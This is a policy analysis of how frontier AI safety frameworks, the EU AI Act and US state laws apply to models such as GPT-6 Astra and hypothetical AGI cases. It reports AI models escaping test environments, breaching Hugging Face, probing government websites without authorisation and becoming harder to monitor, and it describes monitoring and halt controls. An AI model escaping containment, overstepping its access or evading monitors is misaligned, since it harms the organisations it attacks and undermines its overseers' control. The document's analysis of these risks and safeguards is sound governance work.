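OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch. After early tests, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks.

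In July, OpenAI had already disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

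Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical level. That commitment partly explains the pause, but OpenAI might well have paused some training after the breach even if Astra had been a weaker model.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

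The rating led to several restrictions on the release:

- OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested safeguards.
- It gave the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. Organisations that defend computer systems would get them later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch other users could do defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses, but could not use the model to create attacks.
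- It trained the model to refuse more. In tests with requests designed to get round its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The monitoring is expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

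Astra as a whole was also released in stages. Fried reports that it went first to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it "in the coming days".

None of these measures followed from talk of AGI. OpenAI had announced the delay, the extra monitoring and the limits on cybersecurity work by 1 September, before Brockman spoke to reporters on 3 September. OpenAI's three posts explaining its precautions refer to the Critical threshold, and none calls Astra AGI. OpenAI's reason for giving Daybreak Access organisations a short head start is less well documented, but the head start fits the framework, which lists gradual release to wider groups of users as a possible safeguard.

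### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. EconoTimes, reporting on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access, which OpenAI's monitors detected. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes it as the second pause in three months.

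An incident triggered this pause. OpenAI did not need a new rating or a declaration of AGI to stop work, and it restarted after investigating and fixing the security gap. It now trains its research models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful in an agent but makes unauthorised behaviour more of a concern.

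### Release practices that are becoming normal

Several of the precautions OpenAI took with Astra are now common among leading developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release models to selected partners first and have slowed some releases. A staged release lets a company find problems while few people have the model and the safeguards are still easy to change.

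Vetted access is useful for abilities that help both attackers and defenders. A hospital's security team and a criminal might ask for the same analysis of a program, so the company has to consider who is asking. OpenAI's framework suggests identity checks and limits that depend on how much the company trusts a customer. Anthropic lets trusted users bypass some of the filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry.

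Companies have also begun to review models before their own staff use them. This matters because employees may give a model access to valuable code and internal systems months before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that Astra-class models must pass before internal use, which tests whether the model behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review process for models before internal deployment. Since then, OpenAI has required a safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

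The most ambitious of these practices is the safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. If a model behaved well in 1,000 trials, for example, the company would also have to explain why those trials are a good guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. One difficulty is that OpenAI found the written reasoning of the model Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a safety case for Astra could not rely only on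 monitoring that reasoning.

### Can companies be trusted with their own thresholds?

The main objection to these frameworks is that each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made changes that give critics reason for concern.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version still allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It revised the policy four more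 times by July. The August risk report lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes, so that version of the threshold was only months old when Anthropic met it in November.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. OpenAI's April revision also lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted online, concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards would work.

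Astra exposed another gap in the 2025 framework, which describes safeguards for High models in some detail but sets no standard for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced a revision on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. It therefore had to develop the standard while preparing Astra for release, and then judge its own compliance. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced Astra's rating. It had put new security requirements in place by then, so it may have kept to the rule about halting development, but nobody outside the company could easily tell.

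OpenAI has replies to these criticisms. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document" that it expects to change as it learns more. That is reasonable, since a threshold written in 2023 was a guess about models that didn't exist yet. On persuasion, OpenAI argues that the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies already forbid political manipulation. It also attached conditions to the clause about rivals: OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

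Anthropic replies that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also told Axios in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, and that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to pause.

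The competition argument is good, but it mainly supports rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic largely agrees, and recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until that happens, a company is most likely to weaken its framework when competition is fiercest, which is also when the framework is most needed. The Astra case is some evidence against this, since OpenAI accepted a costly delay to a flagship product under its own rules. Some US states now require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, which makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly.

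### Cases A, B and C under a safety framework

Suppose all three hypothetical developers had adopted OpenAI's framework. Cases A and B involve the same large model, so the tests, ratings and required safeguards would be the same. The formal declaration of AGI in Case A would add no duty, but it could serve as evidence, because the Safety Advisory Group considers everything it knows about a model as well as the test scores. The High threshold for self-improvement is roughly a model as useful as a mid-career research engineer, and a developer that had just declared its model AGI would struggle to argue that the model fell below it.

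OpenAI's framework would also cover Case C, the small model that its developer and outside testers consider AGI, because it applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and sets no minimum for training compute or revenue. The model would probably reach the High threshold for self-improvement. It might not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, since it could match most people across most cognitive work and, like them, be unable to find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

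Anthropic's threshold for automating research might be easier to reach in Case C than in Case A. It depends on whether models could replace the company's own research staff at a cost within a factor of five, and a small developer probably has fewer researchers to replace. The Case C model also has a twentieth of the active parameters, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the computing per token.

Company safety frameworks are a weak safeguard in Case C because a small developer may not have one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, covers models that meet the definitions in California's law and the EU's AI Act. A small company whose rules covered only such models could leave out the Case C model, because it falls below the compute thresholds in both laws.

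## Would a declaration of AGI trigger duties under the EU AI Act?

Declaring AGI would not in itself give a company new duties under the EU AI Act, because the Act's articles do not use the term. The closest subject listed in Article 1, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is "general-purpose AI models". The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, its duties for developers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The evidence behind a declaration of AGI could still matter, mainly if the model was small.

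### A comparison with other models, not with people

The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This standard is much lower than AGI because it involves no comparison with people. As a rough guide, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Case C, the small model that outside testers accept as AGI, took 45 times that amount. All three hypothetical developers would therefore have to meet the Act's basic documentation and transparency duties, with or without a declaration of AGI.

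The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act that contains this definition.

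AGI is judged against people and high-impact capability against other models, so a model can meet one standard without meeting the other. In 2024 a model could be among the best in the world and still be far from AGI. If the best models become much more capable than people, an AGI that matched an ordinary office worker at everything might be too weak to count as having high-impact capability.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's official online text, as amended to 27 July 2026. The Commission must adjust this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the original figure still applied in July.

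This presumption covers Cases A and B, the large model with and without a formal declaration of AGI, because the model's training took 48 times the threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) can require notice before training is complete. In Cases A and B, the developer would owe notice well before it had a finished model to call AGI, because the model passes the threshold after about 2% of its training (1 ÷ 48), and anyone planning a run of that size knows this before it starts.

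When a developer notifies the Commission, it can contest the classification by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must be about what the model can do. A company that had just declared its model AGI would find that argument very difficult to make. The developer in Case B could try, but its model would get the same test results as the one in Case A, so it would probably fail too. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

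### Could the Commission designate a small AGI?

The Case C model took 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 45% of the threshold. Before relying on that figure, its developer would need to check what it had left out. Recital 111 counts the computing used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the developer had used a model with 10^12 active parameters to write 2.75 trillion tokens, that would have added

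2 × 10^12 × 2.75 × 10^12 = 5.5 × 10^24 operations

and brought the total to 10^25. The Case C model learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach the threshold if a little under a fifth of them came from such a source.

Even if the true training compute is well below 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer may still have to notify the Commission, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. Article 51 covers any model with such capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and it sets no minimum size. The Commission's summary of Article 52, which is not legally binding, treats the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as alternatives. If a small developer published tests showing that its model matched the best in the world, those tests would be evidence that it had to notify the Commission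 within two weeks.

If the developer did nothing, the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, whose job includes warning of systemic risks and advising on classification, according to the European Commission. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation.

| Annex XIII criterion | Case C |
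|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 5 × 10^10 active, a twentieth of the number in Cases A and B |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, under a fifth of the number in Cases A and B; quality unknown |
| (c) Training compute | 45% of the threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output | Unknown |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy and access to tools | Strong, if the outside tests were sound |
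| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Depends on sales |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Depends on sales |

The criteria on size count against designation, but they can't prevent it. The European Commission "shall take into account" all seven criteria in Annex XIII, which sets no weights or minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission's guidance on AI agents states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation, and both fall under criterion (e).

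None of the listed criteria concerns what a developer calls its model, so the declaration itself would not meet any of them. It might draw the scientific panel's attention, or make it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know how capable the model was. The outside tests are much more useful, because criterion (e) covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities".

However, the tests would have to show the Commission how the model compares with the most advanced models, because Article 51 requires capabilities equivalent to high-impact ones. A finding that the model can do the work of an average accountant, lawyer and programmer would support a claim of AGI but would not show how it compares with those models. Scores on benchmarks also used to test the leading models would show this, and a developer that wanted to attract customers would probably publish some.

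Recital 111 also contains an easier test, under which designation is suitable for a model with capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold" of 10^25 training operations. Leading developers had already trained models with about that much compute by 2023, and a model that independent testers accepted as AGI in 2026 would easily outperform them. The developer could insist on the stricter comparison, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. The Commission would still have a good case if the test results were strong.

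It could also rely on impact, because Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact". A cheap, widely useful model might quickly reach 10,000 business users in the EU. If each paid €2,000 a year, the developer would earn €20 million a year from them, so a company with revenue far below $500 million could meet the 10,000-user criterion.

Once the Commission had designated a model, the developer would have to wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request would have to give "objective, detailed and new reasons". Withdrawing the claim of AGI would be unlikely to be enough, because the model would be no less capable than before.

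### Duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer in the systemic-risk class has four additional duties under Article 55:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and document that testing.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
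- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Of these risks, people most often associate loss of control with AGI, but developers have to assess it for every model in the class.

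These duties are quite general. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

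The Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to have a written safety framework, much like the ones companies had already adopted. The company must also test any model in the systemic-risk class before releasing it, normally with help from independent outside evaluators, and must not release it if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which it must normally give to the AI Office by the time of release. The European Commission's guidance on submissions covers both frameworks and Model Reports.

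This is the closest the EU system comes to a safety check before release, but the developer carries it out. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work follows the Code. OpenAI therefore had these commitments in place before it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" did not add to them.

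### What counts as a serious incident?

The reporting duty is hard to apply because Article 55 places it on developers of models, while the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a medical device. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. One model can be part of thousands of products made by other companies, and its developer may never learn about an accident in one of them.

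The definition also requires harm. If a model escapes from its test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage, the escape may not be reportable, even though a regulator would want to know about it. The Act also doesn't give companies a fixed deadline, as Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay".

The Commission has issued a template showing companies what to put in a report under Article 55, but they still have to work out when they must file one. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and expressly excludes Article 55 reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

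The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model to the incidents covered by the Act's definition, with a deadline of five days. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that only the Act's definition applies to it.

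In the summer of 2026, OpenAI breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither incident fits neatly into the Act's four kinds of harm. Stolen data or a compromised server might count as serious harm to property, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. Both incidents look more like the cybersecurity breaches described in the Code.

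There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers tests. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

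The wording of the definition supports the lawyers' reading. If a model in testing isn't a general-purpose AI model, its developer has no Article 55 duties for that model. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that come from a model's development, and developers may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Neither rule would have much effect if the Act applied only to released models. The exclusion is also a weaker defence when a company tests a model that is already on the market. No court has settled whether Article 55 applies to models in testing.

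The Act's duties might also apply to a company that built AGI and kept it for its own staff. The Act exempts some models that companies use only for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Using such a model inside a company in the EU could therefore count as placing it on the market. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if only employees in California used it.

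The Commission learned of the summer's incidents from the two developers, which informed it before the incidents became public, according to an official quoted by Euronext. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, which suggests that the reporting duty was not working well.

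The unclear definitions matter least when the harm is severe, because a death or a long power cut traced to the model is a serious incident on any reading. They matter most for near misses and accidents during testing, which are often the earliest evidence that a model can do more than its developer expected. That evidence would help the Commission decide whether to designate a small model, as in Case C, but at present it may have to rely on the developer to share it voluntarily.

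### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require developers to reduce risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small developer like the one in Case C, €15 million could be most of a year's revenue. The AI Office says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps the formal powers for when those are not enough.

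The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how the Commission will use some of these powers. The Commission's access to a model may include the source code, the weights (the numbers set by training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This prevents the developer from learning which tests the Commission runs and preparing its next model for them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

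For an ordinary launch, the Commission's powers apply after release and the developer needs no prior approval, as The Next Web reported. Under the July regulation, however, the Commission can order interim measures to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Declaring AGI doesn't break the Act, so an announcement alone would not justify an order. A developer that announced AGI without having done a risk assessment would be much more exposed to one.

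The Digital Omnibus on AI, whose amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the systemic-risk class. The Commission's online text marks every amendment and shows none in Articles 51 and 52. The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does give the AI Office more to supervise. When companies in the same group make both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it, the office is now solely responsible for supervising that system, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own regulators. The regulation also calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

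By 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that month that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. The questions it sent the two companies in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

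The Commission does not appear to have responded publicly to Brockman's statement that the AGI era had arrived. It had sent its first requests at least a week before the statement, and the subjects of its later questions would have needed attention regardless. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on subjects close to AGI, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A series of incidents and technical developments prompted the meeting, rather than a company's claim.

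By late November, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Future Society and two other civil society groups have since urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the appeal.

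They also object in their open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing they used. This matters little in Cases A and B, because a developer could not plausibly report a training run 48 times the threshold as being below it. It matters more for a model near 10^25 operations, where leaving out the computing used for synthetic data could keep the reported total below the threshold. The Commission can demand the records, but it needs enough specialists to check them.

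## Would it trigger duties under US state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none of them uses AGI as a trigger. A company's duties depend on how much computing it uses for training and how much money it makes, so declaring AGI would normally add no duties. The exception is a company that has written AGI into its own safety framework. All three laws penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a state attorney general could hold the company to whatever it had promised to do on reaching AGI.

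### What the three laws require

California's law came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started training one.

New York's law originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's to produce the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

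| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for "large" developers | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that one has happened |
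| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the registration and whistleblower protection requirements start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. The act sets no separate date for transparency or incident reports, so those duties appear to start in 2027 too.

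The three laws cover companies above a compute threshold and place heavier duties on those that are also above a revenue threshold. A business that only builds products on another company's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York. A company above only the compute threshold must still publish a basic report and report incidents. However, the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that did neither.

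Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These requirements apply whether or not the developer considers the model AGI. The laws set no waiting period and don't require a state official to approve the model.

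The term "catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
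- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

None of this depends on how the model compares with people at ordinary work.

### How a promise about AGI could become enforceable

Section 22757.12 of California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty if the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Sections 1421 and 1427 do the same in New York. In Illinois, section 10 creates the duty, and section 25 of the bill's engrossed text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets the penalty.

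The laws list ten subjects that a framework has to address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but leave the substance to the company. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill doesn't set particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company may therefore choose its own thresholds, including AGI.

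Suppose the developer in Case A had published this rule: "If our board declares that a model is AGI, we will not release the model until an outside evaluator has reviewed our safety case." Without the state laws, breaking that rule would only embarrass the company. Under SB 53, releasing the model without the review would be a violation, and California's attorney general could sue. The board's declaration would then have a legal effect, although the duty would come from the company's own rule.

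The exact wording would matter a great deal. A rule that depends on a board declaration is easy to apply, because the board has either made one or not, but it is also easy to avoid, because the board can decline to make one. If the rule instead began "When we develop AGI", the attorney general would have to prove that the model was AGI, with all the difficulties of OpenAI's charter definition.

One dispute has already arisen over the wording of a framework. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. If a company can plausibly call an ordinary safety rule ambiguous, a rule about AGI would need very careful drafting.

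There are other limits on this route:

- **The promise has to be about catastrophic risk.** The laws define a framework as protocols for assessing and managing that risk. A promise to share profits after AGI would probably fall outside the definition. So would OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI, which is in its charter and not in a safety framework.
- **The company can change its mind.** It has to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It could delete an AGI rule one week and declare AGI the next. If it left the old version on its website in the meantime, though, it might be misleading the public about its compliance, which the laws also forbid.
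- **The penalties are small.** From 2028, a first violation in all three states could cost at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. A company might pay that willingly to avoid delaying an important model.

Companies also have a reason not to make such promises. None of the leading developers' frameworks uses AGI as a trigger, and a lawyer advising a developer would probably recommend leaving it out. New York's law discourages vagueness slightly more because it requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois laws.

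### Who would notice a broken promise?

An attorney general can't enforce a promise without learning that the company has broken it. If the board discussed AGI in private and then ignored its own rule, outsiders would probably not find out.

Illinois has the best answer to this problem. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes.

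The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with section 10, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, so the auditor would have to check compliance with any AGI rule in it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is any good, so a company with undemanding rules could pass every year.

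Employees are the other likely source of information. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law and tell the attorney general or a federal authority. That would cover a safety researcher who reported that the board had declared AGI and skipped the promised review. Illinois has similar protections.

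### Is calling a model AGI a statement about catastrophic risk?

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also must not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois copied these rules.

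"This model is AGI" is a claim about ability, and most of the abilities involved have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. If the claim were false, it might cause problems under consumer or securities law, but it probably wouldn't breach SB 53. The same is true of Brockman's remark about the "AGI era", at least as reporters quoted it. A company that announced it had built AGI and also said the model posed no serious danger would be in a different position, because the second statement is about risk.

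A declaration is more likely to matter as evidence against something else the company has published. For example, the developer in Case A might tell investors that its model can work alone at expert level in most fields, but conclude in a transparency report the same week that the model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack without supervision. Both statements could be true, since the model might be weak at hacking or have good safeguards. But the attorney general would have an obvious reason to ask for the test results, and a company that hadn't tested the model properly would find it hard to show that the report's conclusion was reasonable.

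### Models that a company keeps for itself

A company that built AGI and used it only internally would not have to publish a transparency report, because these laws require one when a company deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. The framework must still explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months.

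In California, the company sends the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. The company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company informs the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to any change to the schedule.

Declaring AGI doesn't start this reporting or bring the next summary forward. Three months could be a long wait if the model is helping to build its successor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a critical first step but argues that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. The current law has no separate rule for such AI.

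### Incidents that don't count

Reaching AGI is not a critical safety incident either. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

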